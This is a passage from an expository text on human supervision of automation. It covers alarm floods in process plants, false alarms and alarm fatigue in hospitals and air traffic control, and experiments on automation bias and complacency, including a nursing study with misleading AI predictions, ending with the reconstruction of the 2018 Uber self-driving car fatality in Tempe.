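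| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

These figures are at least 15 years old, and a software vendor's customers may have had worse alarm systems than other plants. Still, at the peak alarm rate for oil and gas, an operator would get a new alarm every 2.7 seconds, barely enough time to read each one.

A plant can have a flood and still meet the daily average, since 144 alarms in ten minutes and none for the rest of the day would meet the target exactly. The standards therefore also limit the time in flood to less than 1%, but this is a weak test. One percent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so a plant could have a five-hour flood and stay within this limit, failing only on the peak rate. The IChemE Safety Centre notes that operators hardly need alarms when a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during upsets, when they would be most useful.

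### Deciding which alarms to keep

Engineers reduce the alarm load through rationalization, in which a team reviews every alarm and records why it exists. Under HSE's principles, each alarm should be relevant to the operator, have a defined response, and sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. Information that needs no response should not trigger an alarm, but it may still be worth displaying. The fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) classes alerts, events and prompts separately from alarms.

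A full review takes a lot of work, so many plants start with the "bad actors", the few alarms that go off most often. At one petrochemical plant described by the Energy Institute, nine alarms produced 85% of all alarm activity. One of them went off 921 times in a week, or about every 11 minutes, which is nearly the recommended rate for all alarms combined. Removing many alarms does little for operators if the busiest ones remain. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the number permanently on from 30 to eight, but the average rate fell only 26%, from about one a minute to about seven every ten minutes.

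Some of the most frequent alarms chatter, meaning they switch on and off repeatedly as a reading hovers around its limit. Engineers can add a deadband, so that a low-level alarm that sounds at 3.0 meters clears only at 3.2. They can also add a delay, so that the alarm sounds only if the level stays low for, say, 20 seconds. The delay reduces the operator's time to respond and may leave too little when the level is falling fast.

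Prioritization helps an operator choose among the remaining alarms. The target is about 80% low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, which would give 11 high-priority alarms in a flood of 220. With the actual share of 35%, there would be 77, about one every eight seconds, and the label would hardly narrow the search. The IChemE Safety Centre lists a related mistake, in which designers give similar priority to a cause and its effects. When a pump stops, the operator needs to see that before the low flows and rising temperatures it causes.

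Suppression hides alarms that are not currently useful. A program can do this by rule, for example by blocking the low-flow alarm on a pump that the operator has switched off. Operators can also "shelve" a nuisance alarm, usually for a limited time. The limit matters because a shelved alarm that has been forgotten gives no warning, just like one that has failed. A rule based on a wrong status is just as dangerous. If the control system records a running pump as off, it will suppress the alarm for a real loss of flow.

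### What hospital monitors detect

An intensive-care monitor measures heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when one of them crosses a limit. In 2010 a patient at a US hospital died after several low-heart-rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators attributed this partly to alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly, or not at all, after hearing many alarms that needed no action.

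Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm for 31 days in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, which had 77 beds and treated 461 patients in that time (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes, more than twice the rate recommended for a refinery operator.

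Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. They compared the heart's electrical signal, recorded from seven angles called leads, with blood pressure and oxygen readings where available, and found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. One patient produced 45% of all the alarms, so the overall figure is less representative of the other patients. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

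About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were false, compared with 87% of those for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. Many of the true alarms also needed no treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 tachycardia alarms were true, but only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. A nurse who had learned from experience that the tachycardia alarm could wait would still have been right nearly every time.

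The monitors often recorded signals that could have shown an alarm was false. In one case, six ECG leads appeared to show ventricular tachycardia, but the seventh lead and the blood pressure showed a normal heartbeat. The false signal probably came from movement such as toothbrushing. The seventh lead was not one of the two displayed on the bedside screen, so a nurse looking there would have seen a convincing emergency. The patient with the most alarms also had one good lead that the software could have used to count heartbeats. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors use all the available leads.

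Monitor settings caused many of the remaining alarms. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat of 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the monitor's upper alarm limit was set at 130. The monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days, although a nurse could have raised the limit and changed the irregular-rhythm alarm to a silent message. The monitor's pacemaker mode was off for two-thirds of the patients with pacemakers.

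### Why an accurate alarm can be mostly false

Better detection alone would not solve the problem, because emergencies are rare. Suppose a monitor checks for an event that is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. It catches 99% of the events (its sensitivity) and wrongly sounds in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong (its false-positive rate). In 100,000 checks there will be 100 events, and the monitor will catch 99 of them. There will also be 99,900 checks with no event, and 5% of those gives 4,995 false alarms. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are true, is

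99 ÷ (99 + 4,995) = 1.9%

Some changes help much more than others:

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.5% | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| Events are ten times as common | 990 | 4,950 | 17% |
| A second, independent check of the same accuracy must agree | 98 | 250 | 28% |

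Perfect sensitivity makes almost no difference, because missed events were not the problem. Using the monitor only on high-risk patients helps as much as a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate and requires no technical change. Adding the second check helps most, but it misses one more event in 100 and works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. In the suspected toothbrushing case, the movement that disturbed the heart signal also produced a false breathing rate of 162 a minute. Requiring those two signals to agree would not have helped, but the blood pressure reading would have exposed the error.

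### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance because each alarm is less likely to be true, while missed events reduce reliance because silence becomes a less reliable sign that nothing is wrong.

The monitor in the example gives a nurse little reason to comply with its alarms, because only 2% of them are true. The nurse has excellent reason to rely on its silence, because an event is present in only 1 of about 95,000 silent checks. A monitor that never gave a false alarm but caught only half of the events would have the opposite effect. The nurse should respond to every alarm but would also have to keep checking the patients, because silence would only halve the risk of an event, to 1 in 2,000 checks.

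Designers usually prefer false alarms to misses. In theory, a person should respond whenever

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the alarm is true, L is the harm from ignoring a true one, and C is the cost of checking. At 2%, a check is worthwhile if a missed event is more than 50 times as bad as a wasted trip. It nearly always is in intensive care, but the cost of checking rises as alarms pile up. If each of 187 alarms took two minutes, one patient would need more than six hours of alarm checks a day, and the nurse would have to take that time from other care.

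Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, studied this competition for attention. Student pilots performed a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the students complied less often, and their tracking improved. This improvement helps explain why people ignore alerts even when they know that some are true.

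### Filming nurses' responses

In the best-known hospital study, *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children at a children's hospital. They recorded 210 hours of care, using up to six small cameras in patients' rooms. Half the children were in intensive care and half were on a general ward. Only 12.9% of the clinical alarms in intensive care and 1.0% of those on the ward required action.

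The researchers measured how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room when a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was there. They compared this response time with how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action.

| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Intensive care: median, modeled time (minutes) | Ward: median, modeled time (minutes) |
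|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6, 2.8 | 9.8, 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3, 5.3 | 11.6, 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0, 8.5 | 8.3, 15.6 |

In intensive care, the modeled and median response times both rose steadily with the number of earlier alarms. On the ward, the modeled time doubled, but the median was lowest after the most alarms. The two measures differed there because some responses were much slower after many alarms, although the typical response was not. Ward nurses responded to three-quarters of new alarms within 18 minutes when there had been few earlier ones, but within 58 minutes when there had been 80 or more.

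These results are consistent with alarm fatigue but do not prove it. The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A child whose monitor sounds constantly may also have a busier nurse, or one who knows that the sensor keeps slipping off. The messages sent to the nurses' phones also gave only the room number and the word "monitor", not what had triggered the alarm.

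In 2017 the group published a second video study, Bonafide, Localio and colleagues' *Video Analysis of Factors Associated With Response Time to Physiologic Monitor Alarms*. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for others. The nurses were evidently still listening, and they prioritized alarms fairly well by likely danger, but a true alarm of a less urgent type could still go unanswered for ten minutes.

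Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift, which would roughly triple them over eight hours. Ordinary tiredness could explain this. Bonafide and colleagues suggested that years of exposure to useless alarms may matter more than exposure in the previous two hours, which they had measured in 2015. If they are right, a quiet week would not restore a nurse's trust in the monitors, and short experiments would underestimate the harm.

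### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

According to the cry-wolf account, people exposed to more false alarms respond more slowly, or less often, to true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested this on working controllers. A conflict alert warns that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. The researchers used radar tracks for 497 alerts at five US facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, and how quickly.

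Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to miss true ones and no slower to respond, and no more aircraft came too close there. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

That last result suggests why false alerts did not seem to affect the controllers. A controller is already watching the aircraft on radar and can judge an alert in seconds, whereas a nurse in another room has to walk to the patient. The controllers' alerts were also true about half the time, much more often than most hospital alarms. The study is good evidence that false alarms do not inevitably make people ignore true ones, but it provides little evidence about alarms that are true 2% of the time. Five facilities are also too few to rule out a modest effect, because they may have differed in traffic, staffing and much else.

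Other estimates of how many alerts are useless vary widely. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for aircraft between airports and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on whether controllers responded. That is reasonable for counting nuisances but would be a poor test for cry-wolf effects, because an important alert that a controller ignored might be counted as a nuisance.

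In an extreme case from West Africa, a system for high-altitude air traffic produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) attributes the false alerts partly to technical causes. About one alert a day is too few to be a flood. These controllers need alerts that are more often true, so meeting a limit on the number of alarms, as in a refinery, would not help them.

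### Trials of quieter hospitals

Boston Medical Center achieved one of the largest reported reductions in alarms without buying new equipment. In a 24-bed cardiac unit, staff widened the default heart-rate limits, adjusted limits to individual patients and changed the electrodes every 24 hours. They also removed many low-level warnings and raised heart-rate alarms from "warning" to "crisis", so that staff had to respond to the alarms that remained. Becker's Hospital Review's *Boston Medical Center reduces cardiac unit alarms by 89%* reports a weekly average of 87,823 audible alarms in the two weeks before the change and 9,967 during a six-week pilot, or about 520 and 60 per bed per day.

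ECRI, a nonprofit that studies medical safety, reports no negative effect on patients in *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*. This is encouraging, but the pilot was too small to rule out serious harm. Even with every bed full, it covered only about 1,000 patient-days. If the new settings caused one serious event every 336 patient-days on average, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in six weeks. The hospital later extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, where alarms fell from 1 million a week to 400,000, according to Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue*. This 60% cut is a more realistic expectation for a whole hospital than the 89% cut on one unit.

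Smaller cuts in alarms may not be enough for staff to notice. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue* reports that new default settings and a standard training session reduced recorded alarms in a transplant and cardiac intensive-care unit by 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319. The study concluded that this was not enough to improve alarm fatigue, but only 24 of the 39 nurses who answered the first survey also answered the second, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

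Alarm counts also don't measure how nurses respond. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* measured those responses directly in intensive care. A response counted as effective if a nurse checked the alarm, interpreted it and dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Silencing an alarm without investigating did not count. After nurses received the manual, the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

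More recently, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nurses at one point in time, which is called a cross-sectional design. Such a survey can measure how tired of alarms nurses are, but not whether fewer alarms would keep more patients alive.

Answering that would take a very large trial. In San Francisco, 7.6% of the patients died in the hospital. By a standard approximation, a trial comparing two alarm policies would need about 10,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 6.6%. At 461 patients a month, those five units would take almost four years to enroll all 21,000. Response times and missed emergencies are easier to study and closer to what the alarms are supposed to change.

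## Experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

The heart monitors in San Francisco were wrong so often that nurses had good reason to doubt them. But when automation is almost always right, people stop checking it, as the Royal Majesty's officers did with their GPS position. An accident report can seldom establish how often a crew checked an instrument before the accident, or whether another crew would have done better. Psychologists have therefore built small simulations in which they decide when the automation fails and count how many failures people catch.

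### Monitoring alongside other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a manual tracking task, managed the fuel, and watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. An automated routine also looked for malfunctions, but participants had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

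After about 20 minutes, people monitoring automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring automation whose reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was.

The participants were evidently able to spot the failures, but they missed them when other work competed for their attention and the automation's reliability had stayed steady. The experiment mainly compared steady with changing reliability, so it does not show that people miss more simply because the automation is better. Still, 20 minutes is a short time, which suggests that operators don't need a long record of success before they begin to check less.

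### Errors of omission and commission

This experiment left open how people would have done with no automation at all. Skitka tested this with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid, and reported the results to NASA in *Automation*. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. The aid announced them and recommended a response, but it stayed silent about six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid was not completely reliable, but that the map and gauges were always right.

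An error of omission happens when a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without an aid. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one followed none, and 23% followed all six, although the correct readings were on the same screen.

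The aid still improved the overall score:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events that it got wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aided students got about 11 more of the ordinary events right and about six more of the other events wrong. The aid does more harm than good if each of those six errors is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on an ordinary event. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the aided group, because the other students had no false instructions to resist.

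The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it thought, on average, that it announced only 81%. They relied on it even though they underestimated it, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain these errors very well. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

### Looking without seeing

A student who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulation that let them distinguish the two cases. Participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. When something breaks, an aid names the fault and, in some versions, recommends what to do. The readings needed to verify the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant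 clicks on them, and then appear for ten seconds. Most faults take two to four readings to verify, and the researchers can tell from the clicks whether a participant saw them before accepting the diagnosis.

In two 2008 experiments, Bahner, Manzey and others tested what people did when such an aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants accepted it in one experiment and 75% in the other. These figures are too far apart for either to represent how often people follow bad advice in general. Most of those who accepted the diagnosis had not checked it properly, either this time or earlier in the experiment, but a minority accepted it even after looking at all the information they needed.

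In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found signs of three failures. Some participants did not gather the evidence, some saw that it contradicted the aid but discounted it, and others opened the right readings but did not take them in. The Marco Polo's master, who looked at the chart display but missed its dead-reckoning label, may be an example of the third failure. Easier access to the readings might help people who don't check them, but it would do little to prevent this third failure.

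Researchers have not settled on one explanation of automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses an account based on mental shortcuts and another based on overtrust. Overtrust does not easily explain the behavior of Skitka's students, who followed the aid even though they underestimated it.

### Diagnosis or recommended action

The effect of an aid also depends on how much of the work it does. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on either the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do about it. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots made worse decisions than with no aid, even though the motion of the aircraft contradicted the aid. Decisions worsened more with the aid that recommended an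 action.

Eighteen experiments that compared different amounts of automation show a similar trade-off. They used different tasks and scales, so averaging their raw scores would make little sense. A rank correlation avoids this. Take every pair of versions within an experiment and count the pairs in which the more automated version gave the better result (C) and the pairs in which it gave the worse one (D). Leaving ties aside, the correlation is

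τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The measure is 1 if more automation always gives a better result and −1 if it always gives a worse one. It averaged 0.51 for routine performance, with the automation working, and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The second average means that more automation made the takeover worse in about twice as many pairs as it made it better. People's awareness of what the system was doing also tended to decline as automation increased, but the results varied a lot between experiments.

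The trade-off was steepest when the automation went from analyzing information to choosing or carrying out an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Only some of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from very few experiments. The negative correlation still makes sense, because a person who has to choose the action needs to keep track of the situation.

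Some results don't fit this pattern. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, people had the most trouble returning to manual control after using the most automated aid, but they were about equally prone to accept an aid's mistakes at every level of automation. In an earlier experiment, people checked more carefully when the aid would act unless they vetoed it, perhaps because they had a fixed period in which to object. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and some researchers doubt that averages from simple tasks can predict what will happen in a complex plant. If operators may have to take over suddenly, the results support leaving them at least part of the choice of action, but they don't identify a safe level of automation.

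### Nurses and misleading predictions

The largest recent experiment of this kind tested a tool much closer to one that people use at work. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive-care cases. In every case the participants could see the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data. They worked under four conditions:

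- no AI assistance
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that pointed out relevant data
- the prediction and the annotations together

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for patients who turned out to be emergencies and low for the rest. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that, compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

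The researchers measured the change in concern against how well participants told emergency patients from the others without AI, so the percentage is not a share of wrong answers and can exceed 100%. Suppose that, without AI, participants give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 100% degradation is a shift of 3 points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient gets a 4, the same rating other patients averaged without AI. At 120%, the shift is 3.6 points and the emergency patient gets a 3.4, which means participants are less worried about someone who needs urgent care than they were about a typical patient who doesn't.

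Adding the annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even though they pointed to the data behind each case and so might have exposed the bad predictions. The annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's, but weaker. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) quotes Rayo as saying that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

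These results are also evidence against the idea that a person and an algorithm will cover for each other's weaknesses. The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy when they worked alone, but its misleading predictions led participants to misjudge those cases too. A person's judgment is a useful check on the algorithm only if they form it independently, and these participants saw the prediction along with the patient's data.

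An average can hide this damage. Suppose an algorithm is as helpful as the best predictions in 90% of cases, improving judgment by 60%, and as misleading as the worst in 10%, reducing it by 108%. The average change is

0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 108 ≈ +43%

A hospital that looked only at this figure would judge the tool a success, even though its nurses would be unable to tell an emergency from a stable patient in one case out of ten. Morey, Rayo and Woods therefore want developers to test people and AI together, and to report results separately for cases where the AI does well, poorly and in between.

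The experiment measured participants' concern about past cases rather than how they would treat patients. A nurse at work can also walk over to the patient, ask a colleague or look again in ten minutes. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond. With 462 participants, though, the basic result is unlikely to be due to chance differences in who took part.

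### When checking less makes sense

All these experiments treat a missed failure as a sign that something went wrong with the person. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this in 2000, writing, "To claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*). Someone with several things to watch cannot watch all of them all the time, and even a perfect schedule of checks will miss some failures. To show that an operator was complacent, an investigator has to show that the operator checked less often than they should have.

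The rule for answering an alarm, p × L > C, also determines how often participants should have checked the automation. Here p is the probability that the automation has failed since the last check, L is the loss that the check would prevent, and C is the time the check takes. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and p is 1 in 1,000. If an unnoticed failure would waste an hour of work, the check saves an average of 3.6 seconds and is not worth making. If the failure would waste ten hours, the check saves an average of 36 seconds and is worth making.

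For a person who checks at regular intervals, the rule gives a best interval. If the automation fails at a rate of λ per minute, and every minute of unnoticed failure costs k, then checking every T minutes has an average cost per minute of

C/T + λkT/2

The first term is the cost of the checks. The second is the cost of failures, which on average begin halfway between two checks. The total is lowest when

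T = √(2C / λk)

If the same check takes ten seconds, the automation fails every 100 hours, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed loses ten minutes' work, the operator should check about every 14 minutes. If the automation becomes 100 times as reliable, the best interval grows tenfold, to about 2 hours and 20 minutes, and the average failure goes unnoticed for 70 minutes. Continuing to check every 14 minutes would waste the operator's effort, even though a 70-minute delay would look terrible in an accident report.

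Some of the laboratory evidence fits this argument. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people with no other task gave up almost nothing by watching the automation, and they caught failures very well. The behavior of Skitka's students is harder to justify. Their aid was wrong about 12 events in 100, the gauges were in front of them, and other students had managed to watch those gauges while tracking the target. If the aided students had been saving attention for something more important, they should have tracked the target better, but their tracking was not significantly better. However, a student earning course credit lost practically nothing by missing a gauge event, so L was close to zero.

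*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts the comparison that Moray and Inagaki wanted. It calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation and penalizes departures from it. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model gave a larger penalty to the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation, which supports the claim that they were complacent. However, the best strategy in this model doesn't change with the automation's reliability, while in the calculation above it depends heavily on reliability. Whether operators are judged complacent therefore depends on which penalties the model includes.

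Outside the laboratory, L is often so large that sparse checking is hard to justify. The grounding of the Royal Majesty cost $7 million. If comparing two position readings takes a dollar of an officer's time, the check is worth making whenever it has more than a 1 in 7 million chance of catching an error that would otherwise cause such a grounding. The operator also has to estimate p from experience. After 1,000 checks without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper 95% confidence limit), but someone who has never seen the automation fail is likely to assume a much lower figure.

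### Whether complacency explains anything

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argued that "complacency" renames the thing it is supposed to explain. An investigator concludes that a crew missed a warning because it was complacent, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, so no finding could prove the claim wrong. They also argued that people apply the idea to situations far removed from the experiments behind it.

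Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, mainly to defend situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, three related concepts that the critics had also attacked. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behavior, physiological signals and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance. A large body of experiments had used the concepts to predict performance.

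In the life-support simulation, the researchers recorded which readings people opened before the aid made its mistake. People who had been checking less were more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis. Because checking was measured separately from the error, explaining the error by complacency isn't circular. The result doesn't show why those people checked less, and the effort a check takes and the person's experience with the aid may explain that better than attitude does.

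Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism is stronger for accident reports, where nobody has measured how much the crew usually checked. Calling the crew "complacent" then adds only blame to the statement that they did not check. It also suggests the wrong remedy if the readings were hard to reach or the workload left no time to check them.

The nursing experiment doesn't fit the label well either. According to AI Frontiers, participants did not reliably recognize which predictions were wrong, and follow-up analyses suggested that they had neither made less effort nor consciously left the decision to the AI. The prediction seems to have changed how they interpreted the patient's data, and telling them to try harder would not have fixed that.

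### What happens to unused skills

An operator who notices a failure still has to do the task without the automation, as the copilots of Air France 447 had to. A 2014 simulator study found that airline pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they rarely practiced it. Lack of practice affected the thinking that goes with manual flying much more, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing an instrument failure. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

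Pilots need these skills to notice and diagnose a divergence. An airline that responds to skill loss by having pilots fly more approaches by hand, with every display working, would mostly train the skills that had declined least.

Doctors may lose a skill in a similar way. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas, some of which can become cancerous. Many clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the video. A 2025 study of Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. The doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of these patients after the AI was introduced.

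The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so it cannot show that AI caused the drop. The patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. If clinics tended to use AI for certain patients, the patients examined without it would also have differed from those in the earlier period. A lower detection rate also cannot show whether doctors had lost the ability to see adenomas or were searching less carefully because they were used to AI's help. A better test would randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI, then have all of them examine similar patients without it.

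A finding like this matters even if AI improves detection whenever it is on, because clinics will sometimes have to work without it. The review *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* argues that a system should not count as a success on detection alone if it finds more growths but makes clinicians less vigilant without it. Evaluations should also measure recovery from failures and whether people keep their skills.

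### Testing the remedies

The obvious remedies for under-checking are to tell people to check, remind them on the screen and add a colleague. Skitka tested all three in a second experiment with 144 students, using the same kind of simulated flights. Some worked alone and others in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. The students also received one of three kinds of training, and again had six chances to follow a wrong instruction:

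| Training | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the map and gauges | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, with an explanation of how people over-rely on such aids and the two kinds of error that result | 2.59 |

Only the full explanation made a significant difference. It cut these errors by a third compared with the ordinary training, but students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. It had no effect on errors of omission. When the aid does not announce an event, the student has no instruction to check and no other cue.

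The "Verify" prompt had no measurable effect on either kind of error. It appeared with both correct and incorrect instructions, so the students could not use it to tell them apart, and they probably got used to it.

Adding a second person made no significant difference either. On average, crews missed about 31% of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time. But the copilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for other duties, and each member of a pair could assume that the other was watching. Skitka cites earlier research in which people who watched a screen for brief flashes in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone. A second person is more useful as a check if they have to compare a specific reading and report the result.

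Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that holding professional pilots accountable in simulated flights did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so crews' reports of what they checked may be unreliable.

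There is better evidence for letting people experience failures. In the experiments that Manzey and colleagues describe, people who had seen the aid fail, such as in training, were less inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them properly. They also found that seeing the aid fail affected people more strongly than seeing it keep working. A trainer can therefore mix a few wrong diagnoses in with many correct ones, as long as the trainee learns afterward which were wrong and which reading would have revealed each error.

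A trainee who then spends years with a reliable system may go back to checking less. If a tool gives wrong advice once in 10,000 uses and an operator consults it 20 times a shift, the operator will see an error about once in 500 shifts. Planting one harmless error in every 200 uses would raise that to about one every ten shifts. The system would have to block the planted advice before it could affect anything. The planted errors would also need to resemble real ones, or operators would learn to recognize the tests. Operators must still treat real errors as real, so the software should announce a test as soon as the operator has responded and show whether they caught the error.

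## Safety drivers and remote supervisors of self-driving cars

People who test self-driving cars supervise them on public roads for whole shifts, while the students in Skitka's experiment supervised a simulated aircraft for about an hour. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The woman in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show.

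### The last six seconds in Tempe

The car, a modified Volvo XC90, detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its likely goal and its earlier positions. The NTSB reconstructed the collision from the car's data and a video of the operator:

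| Seconds before impact | Classification and predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg 350 feet ahead; the car is going 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other, standing still | – |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | – |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, traveling along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | – |
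| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | – |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, traveling along the next lane | – |
| 1.5 | Other, standing still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's lane | The software recognizes an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 1 | – | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's lane | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel |

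The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Each time the classification changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and did not use her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to give her a short history, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It could predict a crossing outside a crosswalk only for an object it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

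Herzberg walked roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, or a little over 5 feet per second. Software that kept a record of her positions could have calculated, 4.2 seconds before impact, that she would enter the car's lane about three seconds later, roughly when she did. The residual was also large, at about 5 feet. The software predicted 5.2 seconds before impact that the object would stand still, and a second later it was about 5 feet away. But the software assigned the second reading to a different object, so it could not compare that reading with its prediction.

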